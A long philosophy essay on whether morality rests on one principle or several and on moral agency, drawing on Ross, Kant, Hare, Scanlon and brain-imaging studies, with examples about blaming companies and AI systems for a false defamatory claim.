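# Whether morality is unified or plural, and what that means for attributing moral agency to machines and institutions

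## What it means for morality to be one thing or several, and what a moral agent is

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality is one thing or several. Some trace every moral requirement to a single principle, such as maximizing welfare, or trace all moral thinking to a single human capacity, such as reason or sympathy. Others think morality has several sources that no theory can reduce to one. The disagreement bears on which entities are moral agents, meaning roughly that they can act for moral reasons and deserve blame when they do wrong. Adult humans clearly qualify, but it is disputed whether companies and computer systems do.

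Suppose a small publishing house loses customers because of a false statement that it runs subscription scams. In one version, a reporter with a grudge made up the accusation and posted it. In another, a business-information company printed it in a report. One department collected complaints, another matched them to the wrong firm, and a third sent out the report. Every employee followed the procedures, and nobody knew the result was false. In the last version, an AI system wrote the statement in answer to a search, and no human saw it before the searcher did. The publisher's loss is the same in each version. Most people would readily blame the reporter. It is less clear whether anyone can sensibly blame the company, as distinct from the people in it, and even less clear whether anyone can blame the AI system.

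The AI version has a real counterpart in an interim injunction that a regional court in Munich granted to a publishing house on 28 May 2026, described in Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, had wrongly said that the house ran subscription scams under shifting names. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check the facts for themselves (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares the ruling to an old legal distinction between carriers, such as phone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, and publishers, such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. On the Munich court's reasoning, Google is in the position of a publisher.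 Google has said that it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Liability, however, differs from blame. It settles who must stop, repair or pay, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody answers for them, roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. The proposal classes New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could legally take a cut of workers' tips, as a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal whose owner must put its mistakes right. Farrar points out that the medieval categories were practical methods for managing risk, not moral judgements, so a judge could apply them without supposing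 that any animal had behaved immorally. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the law of AI agents still has gaps, especially concerning the developers of the underlying models. A legislature could close all of these gaps without settling the moral question of blame.

### Three questions about unity

Whether anyone or anything besides the reporter can be blamed depends partly on what morality consists of. The word "unified" is confusing here because people use it for three different claims.

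One dispute about whether morality is unified concerns principles. Monists about principles hold that all moral requirements derive from one basic principle or value. Utilitarians are the standard example. In the simplest version of their view, the right act is whichever one produces the most welfare, so people should keep promises only when doing so produces the most welfare. Pluralists about principles hold that there are several basic principles or values, none of which derives from the others. A pluralist can say that a promise counts for something even when breaking it would do slightly more good. This dispute is about what people ought to do, so surveys and brain scans don't address it directly.

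Another claim is that a single psychological capacity produces moral thought. Pluralists about capacities hold instead that human morality depends on several distinct psychological capacities with no single essence. Research has moved in their direction. An older school of developmental psychologists concentrated on how people deliberately apply explicit principles to cases. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) reviews later evidence, much of it from neuroscience, that emotional responses drive many moral judgements, and describes a moral psychology with more than one system. In *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Fu (2023) concludes that people have no innate mechanism dedicated to morality, and that moral thinking comes from general and flexible learning processes that also do other psychological work. That conclusion is close to pluralism about capacities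 but not identical to it. A child might learn both grammar and morals through a single general ability to learn, in which case moral thought would have one source, but not one specific to morality.

The remaining claim is about whether moral judgements, meaning judgements that something is morally right, wrong, required or permitted, form a natural kind. A natural kind is a category whose members share enough properties, for a common reason, to support scientific generalisations. Gold is a natural kind, but jade is not, or not quite, because jewellers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A chemist who has analysed jadeite cannot infer what nephrite contains. If moral judgements are a natural kind, a psychologist who studies verdicts about killing also learns something about verdicts on incest or broken promises. Otherwise, the psychologist may learn only about verdicts on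 killing. In *Are moral judgments unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley (2014) examine six features that might unify moral judgements, including content, function and brain mechanisms. They conclude that none does, and so favour the view that moral judgements are not a natural kind.

An answer to one of these questions leaves the others open. A utilitarian can consistently believe that people condemn cruelty out of sympathy, disloyalty out of group feeling and incest out of disgust. Utilitarianism is a theory of what makes acts right, and people may form their opinions about right acts in many ways, some of them unreliable. Quigley (2015) takes a similar position in reply to work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that many people, especially conservatives, moralise loyalty to the group, authority and purity as well as harm. Some readers concluded that morality has no deep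 unity. Quigley argues that norms of loyalty, authority and purity matter morally only so far as they tend to promote welfare, above all by preventing harm, but that they do this more often than liberals realise.

A theory can also combine several principles with one capacity. W. D. Ross believed in several basic duties and thought that people know them by reason. Immanuel Kant also appealed to reason but arrived at one supreme principle. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025) offers a recent variant with two principles that people must weigh against each other. One resembles a deontological principle (a duty that does not depend only on results) and the other a consequentialist principle (a requirement to bring about good results). Smith derives both from a proposed solution to an old problem in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. This common derivation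 would make the theory monist if its starting point were itself a moral principle. If the starting point is a claim about what agency is, the theory still has two basic moral principles, which share an explanation.

Several capacities could produce moral judgements of a single kind, just as burning hydrogen and metabolising fat both produce water. Variety among moral judgements would not show that morality is a matter of taste. In *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argues that the experience of making a moral judgement differs between harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity, but adds that parts of morality could still be objective and justified.

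Evidence on one question can still bear on another. Quigley uses an evolutionary account of moral thinking to argue that norms have less authority if they do nothing for welfare. By contrast, Morton (1996), in *The disunity of the moral*, argues that natural facts about human action make it impossible to derive a single best moral code. Both arguments draw conclusions about what morality requires from facts about what people are like, so both need a further premise. One such premise is that a feeling is poor evidence of wrongness if evolution would have produced it whether or not anything was wrong. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all the psychology without changing their moral principles.

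The question about capacities seems to bear most directly on who is a moral agent, because a company or a machine either has a given capacity, to some degree, or lacks it. The number of basic moral principles is the same for everyone, so it does not by itself show who can follow them.

### Agents and patients

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally for their own sake. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes moral patients as recipients and moral agents as actors. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. Hurting the baby is wrong, but nobody blames the baby for keeping people awake.

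Semler lists five ways in which the groups of moral agents and moral patients could relate. They could be entirely separate, overlap in part or coincide; or all patients could be agents, or all agents patients. Familiar cases rule out three of these. Ordinary adults are both agents and patients, so the groups are not separate. Babies are patients but not agents, so the groups do not coincide and not all patients are agents. The remaining possibilities are that every agent is also a patient, which Semler reports as the common view, and that some agents are not patients. A company that people could blame but could not wrong would be an agent but not a patient. So, perhaps, would a robot that acted for moral reasons and felt nothing. Semler sensibly declines to assume the common view at the outset, since it could exclude such entities before anyone had looked at what they can do.

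"Moral agent" is harder to define because philosophers use it in different senses. In Semler's survey, Haksar defines moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality", which ties agency to having duties. Watson ties it to competence, the ability to act effectively in moral matters. Arpaly writes about moral worth, or how much praise or blame someone deserves for an act, and one can infer from this the capacities such a person must have. Semler counts eight senses, including autonomy and being answerable to others.

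In ordinary life, one of these senses can apply without the others. Parents expect a five-year-old not to hit her brother and tell her that hitting is wrong, but they do not hold her responsible as they would an adult. Hospital software might rank emergency patients as well as a good doctor does, but few people would think it deserved praise. A minor wrong can earn blame while minimally decent behaviour seems to earn no praise, and some philosophers doubt that praise and blame require the same capacities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

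Semler uses the gap between duty and blame to distinguish two types of moral agent. A tornado that knocks someone over does harm but no wrong. A "deontic" moral agent can do wrong, and a "responsible" moral agent can also bear the blame for it. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and unintentionally kills animals and finally a woman. He knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler counts him as a deontic agent but not a responsible one.

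One could object that Lennie and the five-year-old are responsible, but to a lower degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but whether an agent can be morally evaluated at all does not. Semler's example is a man who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog, and who does wrong but is not to blame. If a single act can be wrong without blame, there could be agents who are never to blame for their wrong acts. This inference is questionable because the thief is an ordinary adult with an excuse, and his general capacity for responsibility may be what makes it right to call his act wrong. Semler thinks it odd to require this more sophisticated capacity in a case where the thief does not exercise it, which is a fair point but not a decisive one.

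From here on, a moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This demanding definition follows Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). It includes the reporter with a grudge but excludes Lennie, at least as Semler describes him.

### Reasons, feelings and materials

Acting for a moral reason takmore than doing what the reason recommends. A driver may avoid the road past the school because the other road is prettier, rather than to protect the children. The definition requires reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an action and to adjust one's actions accordingly.

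Semler divides this ability into parts with the example of Aleks, who is choosing a path home. The short path is quicker, but taking it will injure a bystander, while the long path will injure nobody. Aleks must first notice that the injury is morally relevant. He must then treat it as a reason against the short path. These steps are separate, because someone might know that causing pain counts against an action and still be bad at reading pain in a face. Finally, he must be able to let the reason govern what he does, so that he takes the long path now but would have chosen differently had the relevant reasons been different. To meet the same demands when the publisher writes in to complain, the business-information company would have to be able, through its procedures, to register that the report is false and damaging, count that against leaving it in circulation, and withdraw it for that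 reason.

Aleks presumably also feels something at the thought of hurting a stranger. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain. Philosophers imagine a "zombie" that functions exactly as a human being does but has no such experience. When it touches a hot stove, it pulls its hand away, cries out and remembers to avoid the stove, but it feels no pain. Semler argues that a zombie could still be a moral agent, though many philosophers think moral agency requires feeling.

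The dispute over companies and machines also depends on multiple realisability, the possibility that different mechanisms or materials produce the same capacity. A child adds with brain cells, a mechanical cash register with cogs and a pocket calculator with transistors. If reasons-responsiveness is like addition, a company might have it through committees and records, and a computer through circuits, so the lack of a brain would not count against either. But this is no evidence that any actual company or computer responds to moral reasons, and someone who thinks moral agency requires feeling can accept the point about addition and still doubt that a committee feels anything.

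## Theories that rest morality on one principle, and Ross's case for several

Mara has promised to meet a friend for coffee at noon. On the way she sees a car hit a cyclist she doesn't know. The cyclist is bleeding badly, and Mara is the only person there who knows first aid. If she stays until the ambulance comes, her friend will wait an hour with no idea where she is. Nearly everyone would tell her to stay. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, used a case much like this one against theories with a single basic principle. Most such theories imply that Mara should stay. They have more trouble explaining why the promise still seems to count for something even though she ought to break it, because on these theories any force it has must come from the same principle as the reason to help.

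### Kant and the laws of reason

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant holds that only rational beings can act on a conception of laws, and that to have a will is to have this ability. A falling stone conforms to a law without knowing it, but Mara can ask what policy she is acting on and whether it could be a law for everybody. On his view, the moral law comes from the agent's own reason, so an agent who obeys it governs herself.

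A policy fails Kant's test if it could not work as a universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives the example of lying to get out of trouble. If everyone did it, nobody would believe people in trouble, and lying would gain them nothing. Breaking promises for convenience fails for the same reason.

As Ross reports Kant's view, Mara must leave the cyclist and go to the café, because keeping a promise is a duty of "perfect obligation" and allows no exception for the sake of "imperfect" duties such as relieving distress. The universal-law test itself probably does not require this, because its result depends heavily on how one describes her policy. Breaking promises whenever it suits her could not be a universal law, but missing a coffee when a stranger will otherwise bleed to death surely could, since people would still meet for coffee. A Kantian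 can keep the test and drop the exceptionless rule, but someone must then judge which features of the situation belong in the description, because the test does not determine that.

For Kant's morality to bind Mara, she must be able to form a principle, examine it, and act on the result even when she would rather not. Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, argues that other animals cannot do this. Mara's feelings may help or tempt her, but the law's authority does not come from them or depend on her being human. In *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, another translation of the same book, the command not to lie holds for other rational beings as well. The last chapter, in a 2005 version titled *Groundwork*, describes the will as a kind of causality that living beings have if they are rational. I would not conclude much from the word "living", since the argument appears to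 depend only on their being rational.

### Total welfare, and Hare's two levels

Utilitarians reach the popular verdict faster. Mara does more for total welfare by staying, because the cyclist may die and the friend will lose only an hour. On the simplest version of the view, that settles what she should do. Yet Mara will probably feel bad about her friend, and most people would think less of her if she didn't.

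In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) explains this with two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing, such as "keep your promises" and "help people in danger". The principles have to be simple because people must learn them and use them in situations that are never quite alike. A firm habit of honesty also guards against cheating, since someone under pressure can easily convince himself that a lie would do great good and little harm. Someone with this habit feels guilty about lying even when it is right to lie. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

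When two of these principles conflict, as they do for Mara, Hare turns to critical thinking, which starts from a claim about the word "ought". He holds that anyone who makes a moral judgement about a situation must accept the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, including those in which they are in someone else's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example: A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B can say "I will put A in prison" without difficulty, but if he says "I ought to", he commits himself to a principle under which C should put him in prison too. In the later version of the argument, B must give the preferences of everyone affected the weight he would give them if they were his own. Mara therefore has to consider being the cyclist and being the friend, and she stays because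 the cyclist's preference is far stronger.

Critical thinking also selects the everyday principles. Hare compares this to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, it is rational to wear one, however vividly someone describes the exceptions. Likewise, a rule about promises is justified by its results over the cases people are likely to meet. One principle can justify many such rules, and a person who lives by them might easily take them for several basic duties.

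Hare's theory makes two demands on agents, which he illustrates with two imaginary characters. The "archangel" knows everything relevant, has no human weaknesses and works out each case by critical thinking alone. The "prole" cannot think critically and gets his principles from other people. Humans are a bit of both. Only beings who lack the archangel's powers need guilt and trained habits, so the theory does not require them of every agent. It does not require a human body either.

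It is harder to tell whether sympathy requires feeling. According to a library summary of *Moral thinking* (Hare, 1981), critical thinking draws on an impartial sympathy that anyone who fully understands other people's predicaments must have. An agent might have this sympathy without feeling anything if it only means giving the cyclist's preferences their proper weight, but the agent probably needs experiences of its own if full understanding means knowing what her pain is like. Hare seems to need only the weighting for his argument from the logic of "ought", though his remark about understanding suggests that experience is needed too.

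Critics of that argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found it implausible that merely prescribing for everyone should commit a speaker to one particular ethical theory. Hare also concedes that people can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements. Kant allows no such escape, because he holds that being rational is enough to bring an agent under the moral law. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, raises the more practical objection that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes. If so, people must constantly do the kind of thinking that Hare expects them to bend in their own favour.

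### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, starts from what people can justify to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, on his view, an act is wrong, roughly, if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement.

The cyclist could object to a principle that told people to keep even minor promises while a stranger was bleeding, because she might die as a result. The friend could object to the opposite principle because it might mean losing an hour in a café. A reasonable friend would drop this objection on seeing how much worse the alternative is for someone else, so the principle that protects the cyclist stands and Mara should stay.

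Scanlon's reasoning differs from a utilitarian's even where the verdict is the same. Suppose Mara is on her way to give a talk and a large audience is waiting. A utilitarian adds up the listeners' annoyance, and with enough listeners the total outweighs the cyclist's injury. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time instead of adding them up. No single listener has a complaint nearly as serious as the cyclist's, so the cyclist's objection prevails however many listeners are waiting.

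An agent in Scanlon's theory must be able to assess reasons, including other people's reasons for objecting. It must also want to justify itself to others as an end in itself, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, this desire is part of what it is to be a moral agent. Somebody who justified themselves only to keep people quiet would not qualify. This leaves open whether the desire has to be felt. It could be a warm concern for other people's good opinion, or a settled tendency to look for acts one can defend and to be moved by finding them. The theory bases moral standing on rational agency, so it does not require a human body.

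In *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, Everson (2007) discusses Derek Parfit's worry that Scanlon's theory is circular. Take the principle that it is wrong to injure some people greatly in order to save others from greater injuries. The natural defence is that injuring people in this way is wrong. But Scanlon cannot use that defence if the act is supposed to be wrong because nobody could reasonably reject the principle. Everson considers a way out based on an analogy with language. A linguist learns what the name "Caesar" refers to from the sentences people use it in, then explains the meaning of those sentences by what the name refers to, so evidence and explanation run in opposite directions. Everson thinks this works for language only because language is entirely a matter of convention, and it is hard to accept that the wrongness of injuring people is too.

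Scanlon offers his formula only as an account of what people owe to each other. He accepts that ordinary morality also covers other matters, such as wasting one's talents or wantonly destroying works of nature. Morality as a whole may therefore have several sources even if the formula is correct.

### Ross's list

Ross thinks even the duties people owe each other have several sources. His provisional list, which he does not claim is complete, has seven kinds of duty. Fidelity is keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make when they enter a conversation. Reparation is making up for wrongs one has done, and gratitude is returning services one has received. Justice, in his sense, is distributing happiness according to merit. Beneficence is improving other people's condition, self-improvement is improving one's own virtue or intelligence, and non-maleficence is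 not injuring others. He later brings justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five kinds.

Ross calls these prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if no other morally significant feature were present. Ross apologised for the term because it suggests a mere appearance, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. He compares such duties to forces on a body, where gravity pulls one way but the body's path depends on every force acting on it. Mara's staying tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Her actual duty is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

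Ross thinks the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to help, so people generally may not kill one person to keep another alive. Promises, reparation and gratitude also normally come before the general good. But he gives no fixed ranking. Suppose that Mara had promised to drive her friend to an operation he has waited a year for, and that the cyclist has only a sprained wrist. Now she should probably keep the promise. Any fixed ranking of promises and helping would therefore give the wrong answer in either this case or the original one.

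Ross thinks that a mature person who reflects on the general principles of duty can see that they are true, much as one sees that two and two make four. Mara cannot be that certain of her verdict in a particular case. Ross likens reaching such a verdict to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. A reader cannot calculate how beautiful it is overall from its separate merits and faults. Mara's promise still matters after she decides to stay, so she has reason to feel some compunction and owes it to her friend to make up for the missed meeting.

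### Why not a single principle?

Ross's main argument against a single principle is about promises. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. If the only duty is to produce the most good, one must break the promise for one extra unit, and Ross thinks hardly anyone believes this.

A utilitarian can reply that the sum is incomplete. Keeping the promise strengthens people's trust in promises, which adds x units of good, and breaking it weakens that trust, which subtracts y. The comparison is then between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise comes out ahead. Ross answers by increasing the immediate good of breaking the promise to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. After subtracting y for the loss of trust, breaking the promise still produces z more good than keeping it,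 so the utilitarian must again favor breaking it. Ross adds the case of two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody will ever know whether he keeps it, so trust in promises isn't affected, yet the promise still seems to bind him.

Ross concludes that the theory leaves out the personal character of duty. It treats Mara's friend only as someone she might benefit, but she has also made him a promise. People who keep a promise are usually thinking about having made it, not about which act will have the best results.

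Hare has a good answer to some of this. He argues that moral training prepares people for common cases, so their reactions to a case as strange as two dying men with no witnesses are poor evidence about what is right. A sound utilitarian upbringing would produce the same reluctance to break the promise and the same guilt afterwards. This seems right, and it means that Ross cannot refute utilitarianism just by pointing to how people feel. But it doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken. To show that, Hare needs his disputed argument from the meaning of "ought".

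W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a contemporary of Ross, criticized his view using promises that seem to lose their force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross describes one in which Anne agrees to give a poor man $100 in six months, but he wins the lottery before she pays. Most people think she no longer has to. A utilitarian can say that the payment would now do little good. Ross says that she really promised to pay a *poor* man, so the promise has lapsed. But Anne never said this, and the obvious reason to read the condition into her words is that promises work better that way. Ross offered his own counterexample, in which a dying man entrusts his property to B, who promises to pass it to C. C knows nothing of the arrangement, and D could make better use of the property. Ross thinks it would be outrageous for B to give it to D, and I suspect most readers will agree.

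### Conflicts without a ranking

Monists also object to pluralism. H. W. B. Joseph argued in 1931 that people's obligations cannot be an unconnected heap. Forty years later John Rawls called a theory without criteria for weighing its principles "half a conception". Hare argued more sharply that when two intuitions conflict, appealing to a further intuition to settle it is circular, and that people can always find some prejudice to support the answer they prefer.

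Ross replies that each duty on the list rests on something plainly significant, such as having made a promise, and that nobody has shown that all duties must have the same ground. He would welcome a neater system, but only if it fit the facts. He also points out that his main opponent, G. E. Moore, faces the same problem. Moore's theory has one duty, to produce the most good, but several kinds of good, so someone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure has no formula for comparing them either.

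The reply works against Moore but less well against a utilitarian who thinks that pleasure is the only good. Ross rightly says that such a person could never trace all the effects of an act. But that utilitarian lacks only information, whereas Ross could know every fact about the cyclist and the friend and still have no rule for comparing their claims. Ross accepts this, and says that judgement after the fullest reflection is highly fallible but is the only guide people have.

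That is a real weakness, though it does not make every verdict arbitrary. If two people disagree about whether Mara should stay, they can still ask how badly the cyclist is hurt and what the meeting meant to the friend, and one of them may have overlooked something. If they agree on those points and still disagree about what she should do, Ross gives them no other way to settle the question. Whether such judgement could ever be written down as rules is a separate dispute.

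Some monists try to account for Ross's duties by counting a broken promise as bad in itself. Mara's broken promise then counts in the total of good and bad along with the cyclist's injury, and a small gain in welfare no longer justifies breaking one's word. This keeps the single principle and agrees with most of Ross's verdicts. But somebody must now decide how much welfare it takes to outweigh a broken promise, a comparison that Ross left to judgement.

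### What weighing asks of an agent

A pluralist agent therefore has to weigh considerations that have no common unit. Mara must remember what she promised, see what the cyclist needs, and decide between them. On Ross's view, the promise matters as a fact about the past, so an agent that could only forecast future welfare would miss this reason for keeping it. A pluralist agent would also have to take account of any wrongs it had done and favours it had accepted.

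Even if Ross is right that there are several basic duties, an agent may not need a different capacity for each. People choosing a flat weigh rent against daylight without using a separate faculty for each. A theory with one principle can also involve more than one capacity, as Hare's does when it gives human beings two kinds of moral thinking. We cannot tell from Ross's list of duties which capacities people rely on. Gratitude may depend on an emotion and promise-keeping on learning a shared rule, or people may, as some psychologists think, see every wrong as a kind of harm.

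## Whether moral judgements have a common nature

People call it wrong to break a stranger's arm, to copy in an exam and to sleep with one's sister, but these judgements may have little in common except the word. *The Disunity of Morality* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2017) compares morality to memory, which philosophers and psychologists used to think was a single thing. Now they distinguish remembering that a bat is a mammal from remembering the bat one saw yesterday, and they study the two separately. Some people with amnesia keep most of their general knowledge but cannot remember yesterday, so a psychologist who tested only their vocabulary would wrongly conclude that their memory was fine.

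### Six candidates for a common feature

With the psychologist Thalia Wheatley, Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2012 and 2014 that moral judgements likewise have no common nature. By their strict standard, a feature unifies moral judgements only if all of them have it, other judgements lack it, and researchers can use it to generalise from some moral judgements to the rest. They argue that content, phenomenology, force, form, function and brain mechanism all fail this standard.

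Moral judgements would share content if they were all about the same thing, and the obvious candidate is harm. The usual counterexamples come from Jonathan Haidt, who wrote stories about acts that disgust people but hurt nobody. *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (Stich 2024) retells two of them. In one, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. In the other, a man buys a dead chicken every week and has sex with it before cooking it. Many participants condemned such acts while saying that the acts harmed no one. A defender of the harm proposal could widen "harm" to include damage to the man's soul or to public decency. But the wider the definition, the more non-moral judgements it covers, such as the judgement that smoking is foolish.

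The phenomenology of a moral judgement is what it is like to make it. Sinnott-Armstrong had already argued that this differs between, for example, judgements about harm and judgements about impurity. One response is that people experience every moral obligation as a demand on them. But someone who thinks that Nero treated his mother badly feels no demand, and a guest who forgot to thank the host may feel a strong one without considering it a moral matter.

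Moral judgements might instead have a special force, in that people treat moral wrongs as more serious than other lapses. But some moral wrongs are trivial. Stich mentions research in which participants rated wearing pyjamas to school as worse than stealing a pencil.

Hare's formal requirement that a judgement extend to every exactly similar case may hold for all moral judgements, but it also holds for many non-moral ones. A doctor who says that this patient ought to take penicillin must say the same of any patient like this one in every relevant way.

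A shared function, such as helping people live together, has a similar problem, because traffic laws and table manners do that too. It is also hard to see how condemning the man with the chicken helps people live together if he keeps his habits private.

These counterexamples count against any feature claimed to be present in every moral judgement and absent from everything else. They don't rule out a looser unity, and few categories in psychology or biology would pass such a strict test. Researchers have tested the remaining candidate, brain mechanism, more directly than the others.

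### What brain scans have found

In *Is Morality Unified?*, Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the brain through blood oxygen. They wrote short scenarios about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, along with neutral ones, tested them on 75 people, and kept 14 of each type. They kept a moral scenario only if at least 80 percent of pilot participants put it in its intended category, no more than 20 percent put it in either of the others, and between 30 and 70 percent called the act wrong. The last requirement was meant to let the researchers record people giving both answers.

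Thirty-eight other adults then read each scenario in a brain scanner and pressed a button for "wrong" or "not wrong". When they judged a harmful act wrong, areas used to understand and imagine actions were more active than they were for neutral scenarios. Dishonest acts engaged areas involved in working out what other people believe. Disgusting acts engaged areas involved in emotion, including the amygdala.

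Only one small region responded to all three, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, behind the upper part of the forehead. It probably does not detect wrongness, because it also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants judged *not* wrong. Parkinson and colleagues note that it is active when people think about one another and when they face ambiguous information. The moral scenarios, unlike the neutral ones, were ambiguous by design.

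This is fairly good evidence against a brain region devoted to moral judgement, but weaker evidence that there are three kinds of moral judgement. Someone who reads about a punch imagines a movement, and someone who reads about a forged signature thinks about who believes what. They would probably do so even if nobody asked them whether the act was wrong. The disgusting scenarios also contained more emotion words and aroused stronger feelings. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the differences came mainly from what the scenarios were about. They also compared "wrong" with "not wrong" verdicts within each category, which comes closer to testing the judgement itself. They found no significant difference, but say the study lacked the statistical power to detect a subtle one.

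Later work on disgust supports the worry about content. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, scanned 22 people and found that moral violations and ordinary disgusting things activated overlapping brain regions, but the overlap came from disgusting details in the moral stories, not from the violations themselves.

According to moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with several colleagues, people are born ready to learn norms about a handful of recurring matters: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. Later versions add liberty and oppression. Everyone has all of these "foundations", but cultures and political groups weight them differently, which is how the theory explains the differences Haidt found between liberals and conservatives.

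In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues tested whether these categories correspond to anything in the brain. They scanned 64 people who were rating short descriptions of violations. Some described moral violations, such as cheating on a test, and others described breaches of social custom, such as drinking coffee with a spoon (UC Santa Barbara, *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*). All types of moral violation engaged a common network more than these breaches did. The network includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. People use much the same network to think about other minds.

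Within the network, however, the finer patterns of activity differed between foundations. The team trained a computer program to tell from these patterns which foundation a participant was considering. According to a description reproduced in *Moral reasoning found to display characteristic patterns in the brain* (Tasoff, 2023), the team repeatedly trained the program on all the participants but one and tested it on the one left out, so it had to find patterns that different people share. Hopp concludes that monism and pluralism need not exclude each other, since the foundations share brain regions but have distinct patterns of activity within them.

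Hopp compares this to vision. Looking at a house and at a face both activate the ventral temporal cortex, but in patterns that are easy to tell apart. The comparison is apt, but it supports pluralism less than Hopp suggests. Nobody infers from these patterns that seeing houses and seeing faces are unrelated abilities. Patterns can differ because the brain is doing different things or because it is processing different material in the same way.

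In *MoralNet* (Lauer, 2025), thirty people judged 120 images while lying in a scanner. A program could then distinguish every pair of ten moral categories using only data from the occipital lobe, the part of the brain that handles vision. This is probably because pictures of cruelty and pictures of loyalty look different, so the result doesn't show that people have ten moral faculties.

In *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022) set out in advance what results would support the theory. They scanned 27 people and used a statistical method that separates brain activity into uncorrelated components. One component for each foundation would have been strong evidence that the foundations are separate modules in the brain. One for each of the theory's two broad groups (harm and fairness; loyalty, authority and purity) would have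 been weaker evidence. They found two components, which separated moral violations from breaches of custom and set some foundations apart from others, but not in the way the theory predicts. Authority, in particular, did not group with loyalty and purity. They call this partial evidence for modules. They also point out that failing to find modules in the brain would not have refuted the theory, because its foundations are supposed to be parts of the mind's organisation and not places in the brain.

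Brain activity is also partly shared and partly distinct across moral content when people aren't asked for a judgement. Chen et al. (2025) scanned people while they watched a whole feature film with no task. Activity differed markedly between scenes of virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion, but these also had a common basis, especially in the temporoparietal junction. In the meta-analysis *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) found that this area and the medial prefrontal cortex were active both when people faced moral dilemmas and when they judged plain wrongs.

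The best recent evidence for unity concerns how wrong people think an act is. In *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues trained a program to predict people's ratings of wrongness from a single pattern of brain activity, and tested it on three other groups. The supplement gives results for a version that excludes the occipital lobe, which removes much of the problem that Lauer's result raises. Across participants, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.71 in the original group and 0.54, 0.51 and 0.39 in the others. Within individuals, it averaged between 0.83 and 0.91.

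Moral judgements may therefore share an element that Parkinson and colleagues could not detect, something like a scale of wrongness. That scale might not be specific to morality, however. People also rate meals and films from bad to terrible, and *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a recent review, concludes that a general system for tracking value handles both moral and non-moral values. By contrast, *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports different brain patterns when people made moral and perceptual choices about identical stimuli, although the same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both types of choice. Because the stimuli were the same, their content cannot explain the difference. This supports a boundary between moral and perceptual choices, but it doesn't show that all moral choices are alike.

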